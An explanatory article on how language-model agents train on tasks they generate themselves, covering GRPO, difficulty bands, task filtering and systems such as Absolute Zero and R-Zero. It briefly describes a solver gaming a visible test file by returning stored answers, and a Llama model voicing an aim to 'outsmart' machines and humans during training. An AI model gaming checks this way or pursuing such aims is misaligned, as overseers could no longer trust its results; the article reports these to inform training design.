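# Self-Generated Training Tasks: Adjusting Difficulty Automatically and Checking Tasks Before Use

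## How an agent trains on tasks it makes itself

Self-generated training tasks are exercises that one AI model writes and another model, often a copy of the same one, learns from. Researchers use them to train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and in particular agents, which are language models that use tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser. To improve through practice, an agent needs a supply of tasks, each with a way to tell success from failure. People can write such tasks, but slowly. According to *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the makers of AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps in which agents run errands, reported five months of human effort.

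Having a model write the tasks removes most of that labour, and the model can write harder ones as the agent improves. But no person has looked at the tasks, and some will be impossible or reward the wrong thing.

Papers call the role that writes tasks the generator, proposer or challenger, and the role that attempts them the solver or executor. The solver's curriculum is the changing set of tasks it trains on.

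### Reinforcement learning on checked tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a numerical score called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-reward attempts more likely. Nobody has to supply a good solution for the model to imitate. A program can assign the reward by checking the result, for instance by running tests on submitted code or comparing an answer with a key. The reward is then usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

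A single 1 or 0 carries little information, because it does not show whether the attempt was better than what the model usually produces. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard algorithm in this work, deals with that by having the model attempt the same task several times and grading each attempt against the group. In the notation of Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, an attempt with reward r has the advantage

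A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

### One turn of the loop

For a small coding task, the generator might write an instruction to produce a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the second-largest distinct value, or nothing if there isn't one. It would also write five test lists with their expected results, a worked solution, and three deliberately wrong solutions, one of which returns the largest number. This package follows the format in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), where the generator writes an instruction, a verification function, an example solution and three failure cases.

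Before the solver receives a task, an admission check runs the task's tests on its worked solution and on the wrong solutions packaged with it. The check discards the task unless the worked solution passes and all the wrong ones fail.

The solver now makes eight separate attempts, and the check runs the five test lists through each of the eight functions. Suppose three functions pass and the other five fail because they don't remove duplicates. For the list 4, 9, 9, 2, those five return 9 instead of the correct 4. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each failing one about −0.77. The update makes the solver more likely to write functions that remove duplicates before ranking the numbers.

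The same eight results also determine the generator's difficulty reward. Liu and colleagues set this reward to 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the share of attempts that pass. It is highest when half the attempts pass and zero when all pass or all fail. Three passes in eight give a reward of 0.75, so the update to the generator's weights makes similar tasks more likely. The solver has also improved slightly by the time it attempts the next batch.

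Systems differ in how they update the task generator and the solver. Liu and colleagues freeze one role while they train the other. In the experiments in *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), both roles share one set of weights, so a single model learns to set problems and to solve them. Zhou and colleagues train only the solver and use a fixed model to write the tasks.

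### Why a fixed set of tasks wears out

If all eight attempts pass, each attempt's reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The solver has used computing time but learned nothing from the reward. The same happens if all eight attempts fail.

How often this happens depends on the solver's chance p of passing the task. For a group of G attempts, Liu and colleagues give the probability of a uniform result as p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts and p at 3/8, that is about 2%, so nearly every group provides a training signal. As the solver improves on the same task, the share of uniform groups rises to about 66% when p is 95% and 92% when p is 99%. Larger groups help only to a limited extent on hard tasks, because the number of attempts needed to keep uniform groups rare grows roughly as 1/p.

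Yang and colleagues trained models only on problems they could already solve. They kept about 4,300 mathematics problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts before training, and ran ordinary GRPO on them. The average score over eight benchmarks rose from 28.15 to 28.93 for a model with 1.7 billion weights and from 35.76 to 38.74 for one with 4 billion. The problems therefore still had some training value, perhaps because a model that solves a problem eight times in a row can still fail on the ninth. The researchers then asked the model for deliberately incorrect solutions and put two of them in each group of eight, so that every group contained both good and bad attempts. The averages rose to 31.53 and 41.22.

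Getting a better contrast on old problems is a real alternative to discarding them, and it takes few resources. New tasks are still needed, because old problems cannot exercise skills they never required. Generated tasks can also become outdated. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) points out that tasks pitched at an early, weak solver may become too easy for a later one and keep using up training capacity. This can also happen to a batch that a model writes once, before training starts, because the batch stays fixed as the solver improves.

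### From Alice and Bob to language models

Agents were setting their own training tasks before language models could write usable ones. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) trained two versions of one agent, named Alice and Bob, in small simulated worlds such as a maze with a key, a door and a light switch. Alice sets a task by acting for a while and then stopping. Bob must either undo everything Alice did or, after a reset, reach the same end state.

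The rewards adjust the difficulty automatically. Apart from a scaling factor, Bob's reward is minus the number of steps Bob takes, and Alice's is Bob's steps minus Alice's own, with a floor of zero. When Bob fails, the formula counts Bob as having used all the steps Alice left. An episode in the maze lasted at most 80 steps. If Alice sets a task in 5 steps and Bob fails it, Alice's reward is 75 − 5 = 70. If Alice takes 30 steps instead, the reward is only 50 − 30 = 20. Alice therefore gets the most reward by setting the simplest task that Bob cannot yet complete.

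In the maze, Alice's tasks formed a clear curriculum, involving no objects at first, then one, and later two and three. A version of Alice that moved at random never used more than one object. In a simpler world, a 25-position corridor, a random Alice gave Bob some useful practice early on but then held learning back, because Bob never had to walk far.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also described a weakness that carried over to later systems. Alice's reward is highest for the single challenge that is hardest for Bob, and she gets no reward for variety. In a swimming task, Alice came to prefer one direction and mostly taught Bob to move that way.

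In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Florensa, Held and colleagues used a neural network to output goals directly, such as a position for a simulated four-legged robot to reach, instead of having an agent act them out. After each round of training, they computed the share of attempts that had reached each goal and labelled the goal suitable if that share was between 0.1 and 0.9. Below that range the robot hardly ever gets a reward to learn from, and above it the robot has little left to learn. They then trained the generator to produce more suitable goals, using a second network that learned to tell suitable goals from unsuitable ones. They wanted a robot that could reach any feasible goal in its world, whereas Sukhbaatar and colleagues used their game mainly to prepare Bob for one target task.

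In both systems, the check took almost no work. Each task was a target state of the world, and a few lines of code could compare the solver's final state with it. An unreachable target might waste some attempts, but no one could describe a task incorrectly, because the task had no description separate from the target state.

Since 2025, language models have written tasks in words and checks in code. The code may not test what the words describe, but this approach allows a wider range of tasks. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model set itself programming puzzles. Zhou and colleagues worked with agents that use tools, in settings such as flight booking and retail service. Training on 800 generated tasks raised a small Llama model's average success rate on existing tests from 12.0% to 23.5%. Chen and colleagues started with only a prompt that named a topic, and their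 model's accuracy at three-digit multiplication rose from 79.1% to 94.8%.

*Explorer-Zero* returns to Alice's method. Its generator explores an app environment, carries out a task there, saves the state it reaches, and only then submits the final wording. A solver trained this way completed 59.67% of AppWorld's test tasks, compared with 62.65% for one trained on the human-made tasks. The results are close, but they come from an environment where a program can inspect the outcome. Yu and colleagues surveyed the field and found that most of the work was in domains that allow such checks, mainly code and mathematics.

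### Hidden checks and independent checks

A check is hidden if the solver can neither read nor reach it while working. It is independent if its result does not depend on the generator's claim about the right answer. These properties are easy to confuse, but a check can have either one without the other, as the second-largest-number task shows.

Hiding the tests on a separate machine does not protect training from a mistake in the tests. Suppose the generator misinterprets its own instruction by not accounting for duplicates, so it expects 9 for the list 4, 9, 9, 2. Its worked solution contains the same mistake and passes, while the three wrong solutions still fail, so the gate admits the task. Of the eight attempts, the five careless functions now pass and the three correct ones fail. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about −1.29, so training steers the solver away from the right answer.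 The generator's reward is still 0.75, because five passes in eight are as far from one half as three are.

Suppose instead that a trusted library routine computes the five expected results, so the check is independent and the results are correct, but the test file is in the solver's working folder. The solver can then open the file and pass without ranking any numbers, by submitting a function that recognises the five lists and returns the stored answers. A designer could block both routes by having the trusted routine compute the expected results for fresh lists, on a machine the solver cannot reach, after the solver has submitted its function.

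The shared mistake in the first case is plausible. *Self-Questioning Language Models* notes that there is "no inherent reason to trust the proposer's solution over the solver's", since both roles usually start from the same model. Outside self-play, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined engineering simulations in which models wrote both the code and its tests. In 71 of the failed submissions it analyzed (28.5%), the code and its reference calculations shared an unvalidated assumption or error. For instance, the model Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and built the misreading into both the program and the expected results. The percentage covers only failed submissions, so it does not measure how often self-written tests go wrong overall.

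For arithmetic, Chen and colleagues count the solver's most common answer as correct instead of using the generator's answer. This check is independent of the generator by the definition above, but it still depends on the model, so the solver is still rewarded for an error that most of its attempts share.

In *Absolute Zero*, Python computes the correct outputs, rather than the generator. How much of the check the solver sees depends on the type of puzzle. In one type, the solver receives a program and an output and must find an input that produces that output. The check runs the same program, but showing it to the solver does little harm because the task is to work backwards through it. In another type, the solver must write a program from examples. Zhao and colleagues hold back half of the input-output pairs, since a solver that saw them all could write a program that simply lists them.

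The solver in *Explorer-Zero* sees neither the generator's actions nor the saved states, so the check is hidden from it. But the target is whatever state the generator reached. A filter confirms that every app or object in the task description also appears in the generator's record of actions, but it doesn't confirm that the description matches that state.

A check written independently of the task generator can still be wrong. SWE-bench is a collection of repair jobs from real software projects, with tests that no task generator wrote. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating checks for agent tasks, reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The screening discarded 68.3% of the tasks. A set of 500 was chosen from the rest, and a year later 26 of those still had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

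## Raising and lowering difficulty by success rate

A task with a sound check is still useless if the solver always passes it or never does. Training systems therefore track each task's success rate, the share of the current solver's attempts that pass the check. Many keep a task only if its success rate falls within a target band. A designer can control difficulty without training the generator, either by changing the settings under which it writes tasks or by choosing among the tasks it has written.

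### Why tasks of middling difficulty teach the most

GRPO's advantage formula compares each attempt with the mean of its group, which turns out to be the same as comparing every passing attempt with every failing one. Suppose k of the G attempts at a task pass. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation for a moment, each pass has an advantage of (G − k)/G and each fail has −k/G. A pass thus gains 1/G for every fail in its group, and a fail loses 1/G for every pass. The update is a sum over pairs of one pass and one fail, and each pair moves the model towards the attempt that passed and away from the one that failed. The number of such pairs is

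k(G − k)

Eight attempts at a task give 16 pairs of one pass and one fail if they split evenly, and 7 if they split seven to one. If all eight pass or all eight fail, there are no such pairs, so the model learns nothing from those attempts.

Over many groups, the average number of pairs depends on the success rate p. Take any two attempts in order. The first passes with probability p and the second fails with probability 1 − p, so the two form a pair with probability p(1 − p). A group has G(G − 1) ways to pick two attempts in order, which makes the expected number of pairs

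G(G − 1) × p(1 − p)

Eight attempts at a task produce, on average, 14 pairs of one success and one failure at a success rate of 0.5, about 5 at 0.9, and about half a pair at 0.99. The training signal is strongest when the solver passes half the time and weakens as the success rate approaches 0 or 1.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which flattens this curve by enlarging the advantages in lopsided groups. A group's weight is then proportional to the square root of k(G − k), so a seven-to-one group counts for about 66% as much as an even split, instead of 44%. Groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails still have zero weight.

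The argument assumes a reward of 1 or 0. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, trained a model to turn written planning problems into mathematical ones and gave partial credit. Code that ran but returned the wrong value earned more than code that crashed, so eight failed attempts could still produce an update. The argument also concerns only the size of the update to the solver's weights. A broken task whose check randomly passes half of all attempts produces as large an update as any good task, but not in a useful direction.

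### Estimating the rate from eight attempts

A task's true success rate is unknown, so a system has to estimate it by running the solver repeatedly and counting successes. Eight attempts per task is a common choice. Jiang and colleagues use it, as do *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which trains small models to call software tools, and *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026), which generates office tasks together with the environments in which agents attempt them.

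Eight attempts is a small sample. A task with a true success rate of 0.9 has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of passing all eight and looking fully solved. Likewise, a task with a true success rate of 0.1 has a 43% chance of failing all eight and looking impossible.

The measured success rate is also imprecise when the true rate is near 0.5. Its standard error, the typical distance between the measured and true rates, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a true rate p and n attempts. At p = 0.5 and n = 8, it is about 0.18.

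Sampling noise affects how wide the target band should be. Suppose a designer wants tasks with a success rate near one half, runs eight attempts at each task, and sets the band from 0.4 to 0.6. Only tasks with exactly four passes fall inside, since three passes give a rate of 0.375 and five give 0.625. A task with a true rate of 0.5 gets exactly four passes 27% of the time, so the band rejects nearly three-quarters of the ideal tasks. A band from 0.25 to 0.75 keeps 93% of them. It also admits about 19% of the tasks whose true rate is 0.9, but this does little harm because those tasks still carry some signal. Acikgoz and colleagues use the wider band and cite sampling noise as the reason.

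More attempts per task would allow a narrower band, but precision improves slowly. Reducing the standard error at p = 0.5 from 0.18 to 0.05 takes 100 attempts per task instead of eight. The main run by Jiang and colleagues took about 73 hours on four H100 processors. Writing the candidate problems and scoring them with eight attempts each took 5.2 of those hours, and training the solver took 43.3. With 100 attempts per problem, scoring could take longer than training.

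The measured success rate can also differ from the rate in training for reasons other than chance. Acikgoz and colleagues estimate difficulty at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's output is) but train the solver at 1.0. They also train with groups of four attempts, so even when a task's true success rate is exactly one half, all four attempts succeed or all four fail one time in eight.

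A problem's success rate also goes out of date as the solver learns. Jiang and colleagues update the rate using the attempts the solver already makes when it trains on that problem again.

### Moving a difficulty setting up and down

The simplest way to act on these measurements is with a threshold controller, a rule that makes tasks harder when the success rate is above one threshold and easier when it is below another. OpenAI used such a rule in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, and called it automatic domain randomization. The hand practised in simulation, where physical properties such as the size of the cube varied within ranges. Training began with no variation. From time to time, the algorithm set one property to the edge of its range and measured performance there. It widened the range if performance was high and narrowed it if performance was low.

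Noronha and colleagues apply the same idea to tasks that a language model writes. Their generator has settings for how many steps a task requires, how much information the request leaves out, and how many distractors there are, such as outdated or near-identical records. In one task, a procurement manager asks whether suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region are performing well enough this quarter. The agent has to find out that "well enough" means 90% of deliveries on time. The policy table that contains this figure also lists an 85% target for a different measure.

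One controller groups the solver's results by the skill each task requires. It makes tasks easier for skills with a success rate below 0.30 and harder for skills with a rate above 0.80, and it limits the size of each change to reduce swings.

The run below is invented but uses those two thresholds. The controller adjusts the number of distractors per task in steps of four until it first reverses direction, and in steps of two after that. The solver trains between rounds.

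| Round | Distractors per task | Success rate | Controller's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.91 | Raise to 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.84 | Raise to 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.22 | Lower to 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.52 | No change |
| 5 | 8 | 0.71 | No change |
| 6 | 8 | 0.83 | Raise to 10 |
| 7 | 10 | 0.58 | No change |

The second increase, to ten distractors, makes the tasks too hard, and the solver fails nearly 80% of the time in round 3. The controller lowers the number to eight and keeps it there while the solver's success rate rises from 52% to 83%. When the controller raises the number to ten again in round 7, the solver passes 58% of the time.

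Sampling error is a smaller problem here than it is for single tasks, because the controller averages over a whole round. With 50 tasks in a round, the standard error of the average is at most about 0.07, which is small compared with the gap between thresholds of 0.30 and 0.80. But the average hides how much success rates vary between tasks. If the solver always passes half of the tasks and never passes the other half, the average is 0.5, which looks ideal, but the solver learns nothing from the round.

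The figures for AutoGym show that this can be a practical problem. Noronha and colleagues generated one set of office tasks at lower settings and one at higher settings. At the lower settings, half the sampling weight went to simple lookups and each task had three to five distractors. At the higher settings, half the weight went to tasks that combine or compare several pieces of information, and each task had three to ten distractors. They ran each of two models eight times on every task and sorted the tasks by mean score into hard (below 0.30), medium (0.30 to 0.80) and easy (0.80 and above). For comparison, they did the same with tasks written by human experts and tasks from Agent World Model, another generation system. The table gives the percentage of tasks in each category for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b, a weaker model from OpenAI.

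| Task set | Opus: hard | Opus: medium | Opus: easy | gpt-oss: hard | gpt-oss: medium | gpt-oss: easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 21.5 | 12.4 | 66.1 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Agent World Model | 4.0 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 9.0 | 13.0 | 78.0 |
| AutoGym, lower settings | 10.0 | 34.7 | 55.3 | 33.4 | 40.5 | 26.1 |
| AutoGym, higher settings | 39.0 | 10.0 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

Raising the settings made the tasks harder, but mostly by shifting them from the medium category to the hard one. For Opus, the medium share fell from 34.7% to 10%, while the easy share hardly changed. Noronha and colleagues describe the harder set as more concentrated near the frontier of the model's ability. By the p(1 − p) argument, however, the set with lower settings looks like better training material for both models. This comparison is rough because the scores include partial credit, so a medium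 score is not quite the same as a medium success rate.

Some of the apparent difficulty also came from defects in the tasks. Before repair, 57% of the 350 tasks written at the higher settings were hard for Opus. After three rounds of repair, 280 tasks remained and 39% of them were hard. A controller that attributes every low success rate to difficulty would have made tasks easier in response to broken ones. Noronha and colleagues therefore check for defects separately when they analyse failures. Their comparison used fixed models and settings chosen by hand, so it doesn't show how well the controller adjusts to a solver during training.

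Jiang and colleagues set difficulty from individual problems instead of applying thresholds to an average success rate. After each iteration, they take the problems that the solver passed three to six times out of eight and find the median number of variables and constraints. They smooth these medians to set the target size for the generator's next problems. The target starts at five variables and five constraints and can rise or fall. Trivial and impossible problems are left out of the calculation, so they can't distort the target, whereas a mixture of them can produce a moderate average success rate. In the examples they print, the number of variables rises from two in the first iteration to nine in the fifth, and is still nine in the fifteenth and last.

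### Filtering a pool of tasks

A system can let the generator write more tasks than it needs and keep the useful ones, instead of steering what it writes. In Jiang and colleagues' work, the generator writes a short story about a planning problem, such as how many units of two products to make with limited labour and materials. It also writes a mathematical version, and a separate optimization program uses that version to compute the best achievable value. The solver reads only the story and must find the same value.

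The filter discards problems that the solver passes in none or all of its eight attempts. It labels a problem hard after one or two passes, medium after three to six and easy after seven. Over 15 iterations, the solver failed all eight attempts on 55.7% of the valid candidates, passed one to six on 32.3% and passed seven or eight on 12.0%, so the filter kept between 32% and 44% of them. The 55.7% probably includes both problems that were too hard for the solver and problems whose story did not match the mathematics, which the pass count alone cannot distinguish.

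A few nearly impossible problems get through the filter by luck. A problem with a true success rate of 0.02 has about a 15% chance of being solved at least once in eight attempts. When most of the pool is very hard, many of the problems solved only once are probably harder than their measured rate of one in eight suggests.

Jiang and colleagues draw training samples from the remaining problems with weights of 0.5 for hard, 0.3 for medium and 0.2 for easy. This weighting scored better than versions that favoured easy or medium problems. Favouring easy problems lowered scores most on the more difficult benchmarks.

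This result doesn't fit well with the p(1 − p) argument, which puts the most weight on medium problems. One plausible explanation is that hard problems stay useful for longer, because they become medium ones as the solver improves. Another is that hard problems teach skills the solver lacks, and that this matters more than the size of the update. The evidence is also thin. One of the two benchmarks where scores fell most has only 42 problems, so a single answer changes the score by 2.4 percentage points.

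Acikgoz and colleagues filter more heavily. In each iteration, their generator writes 10,000 candidate tasks, each consisting of a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct tool call. They then cut the pool to 2,000 in three steps:

- They remove near-duplicates by comparing the combination of request, tools and answer.
- They have the solver attempt each task several times and discard tasks on which its answers rarely agree with the generator's.
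- They sort the remaining tasks into easy, medium and hard by success rate, and select a balanced mix across subject areas.

The second and third steps conflict. The success rate here measures agreement with the generator's answer, so filtering for agreement removes difficult tasks along with mislabelled ones. The balanced mix can then only draw difficult tasks from those that passed the filter.

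Both systems also train their generators, but each paper includes a run without that training. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the average score over six benchmarks rose from 56.2% to 81.6% with the full method and to 75.1% without the generator's own training. The two roles share weights, so the generator still changed as the solver learned. In Acikgoz and colleagues' tests, a model with 1.5 billion weights rose from 24.85% to 47.84% over five benchmarks with the full method and to 41.65% with a frozen generator. Both systems achieved roughly three-quarters of the full gain without training the generator directly. Neither paper reports the same run with unfiltered tasks, so these results don't isolate the effect of the filters.

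### How strict the band should be

A student course project at Stanford found that a strict band can make results worse. The students trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A model trained on a fixed set of puzzles solved 74% of the test problems in at least one of 16 tries. This rose to 78% when the students added generated puzzles, ranking the candidates by difficulty and novelty but rejecting none for being too easy or too hard. Three other versions rejected every puzzle outside a band from 0.2 to 0.6 and solved only 70% to 72%.

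The strict versions estimated difficulty with a separate predictor instead of running the solver on each puzzle, so an inaccurate or outdated prediction could permanently remove a useful puzzle. They also differed from the permissive version in more than the band. In two of the three strict versions, the band rejected about 27% of the scored candidates and a faulty novelty test rejected another 28%, though fixing the test did not improve the result. The test set had only 50 problems, so the gap between 72% and 78% is three problems. On single tries, one strict version scored 52% and the permissive version scored 46%.

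A larger experiment had a similar result. Acikgoz and colleagues reward their generator for tasks with success rates from 0.25 to 0.75, and the reward falls gradually outside that range. When they replaced the gradual decline with sharp cutoffs, the solver's average accuracy fell from 47.84% to 44.10%. Removing the difficulty reward altogether gave 43.54%, only 0.56 percentage points lower than with the cutoffs.

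With a hard cutoff and only eight attempts per task, a small difference in luck can decide whether a task gets full value or none. Jiang and colleagues avoid most of this problem by filtering out only the tasks at the two extremes and using sampling weights to favor some of the remaining tasks over others. A task that lands in the wrong category by chance is sampled somewhat too often or too rarely, but it isn't removed.

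### Ordering tasks and writing them from failures

The order of tasks can matter as well as which ones pass the filter. Acikgoz and colleagues arrange their 2,000 tasks so that early training batches are mostly easy and later ones include more of the harder tasks. They argue that training a solver too early on tasks far beyond its ability produces noisy updates and may teach it bad habits. Starting with easy tasks also lets it practice single tool calls before it has to combine several.

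This kind of staging is less responsive than a controller because the difficulty labels come from the solver before the batch sequence begins, and the schedule moves on to harder tasks whether or not the solver has mastered the easy ones. Acikgoz and colleagues limit the problem by keeping each sequence to 50 training steps and building a new set of tasks for the next iteration. None of their ablations (runs that remove one component at a time) removes the easy-to-hard order, so its contribution to the result is unknown.

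A success rate doesn't show why the solver fails, so Noronha and colleagues also examine the records of failed attempts to decide what the generator should write next. On the supplier question, agents made two typical mistakes. Some used the 85% target instead of the 90% one, and others read only the first page of results and computed the delivery rate from 50 records instead of 96. The system therefore includes a larger share of tasks with competing targets and tasks with several pages of data in the next round. A plain difficulty controller could only respond to the same low success rate by making all tasks easier.

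In a test on gpt-oss-120b, the model's failed attempts showed recurring trouble with time: relative dates, time zones, repeating schedules and the order of events. The system used this diagnosis to write 100 tasks, of which 92 remained after repair. Of those, 89.2% were easy for Opus and 58.7% were easy for gpt-oss-120b. Nineteen were hard for gpt-oss-120b, including all ten that were not easy for Opus.

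The stronger model did better on these tasks, as expected, but it also did better on the general office tasks, as it would on most task sets. Noronha and colleagues did not compare these tasks with time-related tasks written without the failure analysis. More than half of the tasks aimed at gpt-oss-120b's weakness were easy for it, so a system that writes tasks from a model's failures still needs to measure the model's success rate on those tasks before using them.

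## Training the task generator to keep pace with the solver

A filter can only pick from what the generator already writes. If one task in fifty is at the right level, the system has to write and test about fifty tasks to get one. Rewarding the generator for tasks at the right level changes its weights, so it writes a larger share of them. The reward also changes as the solver improves, because the generator is no longer rewarded for a kind of task once the solver finds it easy.

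The choice of formula matters more for training a generator than for filtering tasks. A useless task that passes a filter wastes some of the solver's attempts, but one that gets a high reward also makes the generator write more like it. Training also moves the generator towards whichever success rate has the highest reward, whereas a filter can treat all tasks inside its band alike.

### Three rewards for difficulty

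One common reward is 1 − s, where s is the solver's measured success rate. Zhao and colleagues use it in *Absolute Zero*, except that a task earns zero if the solver passes every attempt or none. Another is s(1 − s), which is p(1 − p) from the previous section with the measured rate in place of the true one. A third, 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, is the *Explorer-Zero* reward written another way. It peaks at s = 0.5 and falls in a straight line on either side. The table compares the three rewards for tasks that the solver passes one, four and seven times out of eight.

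| Generator's reward | s = 0.125 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.875 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − s | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| s(1 − s) | 0.109 | 0.25 | 0.109 |
| 1 − 2 × (distance of s from 0.5) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

Under the reward 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, a task that the solver passes once in eight attempts receives seven times the reward of one that it passes seven times. The reward rises as the success rate falls, but drops to zero if the solver fails every attempt. It is therefore highest for tasks that are almost impossible, although Zhao and colleagues write that it is highest for tasks of moderate difficulty.

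Sampling noise holds this back somewhat, because a very hard task often fails all its attempts and earns nothing. If a task's true success rate is p and the solver makes n attempts, the expected reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n

With eight attempts, this is highest when p is about 0.26. With 100 attempts, the peak moves to about 0.05, so a more accurate measure of difficulty pushes the generator towards harder tasks.

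The other two rewards peak at a success rate of one half, regardless of how many attempts the solver makes, but s(1 − s) is flatter near the peak. A task solved in three of eight attempts gets 94% of the maximum reward under s(1 − s) and 75% under the straight-line formula. The flatter curve seems better suited to small samples, where the difference between three and four successes is mostly luck.

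### Absolute Zero: puzzles that Python can check

In *Absolute Zero*, one model both generates and solves the tasks. Training can start from a single program that returns its input unchanged. Given a few earlier tasks, the model writes a new program and an input for it. The system runs the program in Python and records the output. It rejects programs that crash, return nothing or use certain risky packages, and it runs each program twice to catch those whose output varies.

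The system makes each puzzle from a program, an input and an output by hiding one of the three. The solver has to predict a hidden output (deduction), find a hidden input (abduction) or write a hidden program from examples (induction). For induction, the generator takes a program from an earlier puzzle and writes a set of new inputs and a short description for the solver. Python then runs the program on those inputs to compute the outputs.

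Python also checks the answers. One abduction puzzle gave the solver a program that searches a list of numbers for a run adding up to a target, and asked for an input that would make it output 1. The solver tried the list 1, 2 with a target of 1, stepped through the code and found that it returned nothing. After several more tries it settled on the list 2, −1, 1. The generator had used a different input, but the check accepts any input that produces the right output.

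The generator's reward is 1 − s. The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a badly formatted answer. Zhao and colleagues compare each reward with the average for its role and puzzle type, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same puzzle. A puzzle that the solver always solves can therefore still affect the weights.

Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose open model with 7 billion weights, from 39.8 to 46.8 on coding and mathematics benchmarks. It raised the average of the model's coding variant, which is the same size and also open, from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points respectively, although every training puzzle was about code.

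Training on self-made puzzles did better than training on curated data when both started from the coding model. *Absolute Zero* scored 50.4, and the best competitor listed with that starting point scored 44.3. Self-made puzzles did slightly worse from the general model, where *Absolute Zero* scored 46.8 and a competitor trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems scored 48.6. That 48.6 was the highest score of any competing model, 1.8 points below *Absolute Zero*'s result with the coding model.

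Rewarding the generator contributed little to these gains. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the general model scored 45.4, keeping about four-fifths of the improvement. Removing the earlier puzzles from the generator's prompt lowered the score more, to 43.8. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier puzzles help by making the new ones more varied.

Larger coding models gained more, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for those with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. A Llama model with 8 billion weights improved by only 3.2 points. While solving puzzles, it also occasionally produced disturbing text, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Python scores only the final answer, so this training does not penalize such text.

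### Majority votes in place of a check

For many mathematics questions, no program can confirm the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote instead. It starts with two copies of one model, a generator and a solver. The generator writes a question, the solver answers it ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. The success rate s is the share of the ten answers that match the label.

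The generator's reward is 1 − 2|s − 0.5| minus a penalty for repetition, with a minimum of zero. Huang and colleagues group the questions in a batch by similarity of wording, and each question's penalty is its group's share of the batch. If a quarter of the questions are near-copies of each other, each gets a penalty of 0.25.

After five updates, the generator writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those for which three to seven of the solver's ten answers match the label. The solver then trains on these questions for 15 updates, receiving a reward of 1 for each answer that matches, and the cycle repeats with the improved solver.

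In this system, s measures agreement among the solver's answers, not whether they are correct. If half the answers agree, the solver may be right half the time, half the attempts may have made the same mistake, or the question may be ambiguous and have two defensible answers. The generator earns the full difficulty reward in all three cases.

With questions from a trained generator, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.57 to 49.93 for a model with 4 billion weights and from 48.64 to 53.72 for one with 8 billion. With questions from an untrained generator, the averages rose to 45.01 and 52.10. Training the generator therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the smaller model's gain and one-third of the larger one's. These shares are approximate. The paper's abstract gives the smaller model's gain as 6.49 points, but its results table implies 7.36.

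Huang and colleagues also measured how often the smaller model's majority label was correct, treating stronger models' answers as the truth. They used GPT-4o for samples of 200 questions from each of the first three iterations, and Gemini for a separate measurement.

| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels according to GPT-4o (%) | 79 | 69 | 63 | – |
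| Correct labels according to Gemini (%) | 71.0 | 56.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 |
| Solver's mathematics average | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.12 | 46.52 |

GPT-4o and Gemini make mistakes too, and their estimates differ by 8 to 14 points, but both show the labels getting worse with each iteration. One likely cause is that the generator succeeded in making the questions harder, which makes the solver's most common answer less likely to be right. The solver from the first iteration agreed with GPT-4o on 59% of the first iteration's questions but only 47% of the third's.

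More than half of the labels in the third iteration were wrong, as judged by Gemini, but the solver's score kept rising until it fell in the fourth. When the generator and solver were the same model, labels were worse from the start (63.4% correct in the first iteration and 32.6% in the third), and the score fell from the second iteration onwards.

Chen and colleagues also use majority votes in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, but with a simpler reward. The generator gets 0 if all the solver's answers agree or all differ, and 1 otherwise. This formula does not favour a success rate of 0.5 over one of 0.9. The arithmetic questions still became harder, from 563 + 247 − 189 at the start to 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 after 20 steps.

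For programming, their generator writes five tests with each problem, and the solver's reward is the share of tests that its program passes. The generator earns a reward of 1 if the program passes some tests but not all. This differs from a success rate over repeated attempts. If the solver made the same mistake every time and passed three of the five tests, the generator would still earn its full reward, even though identical solver rewards give GRPO no training signal.

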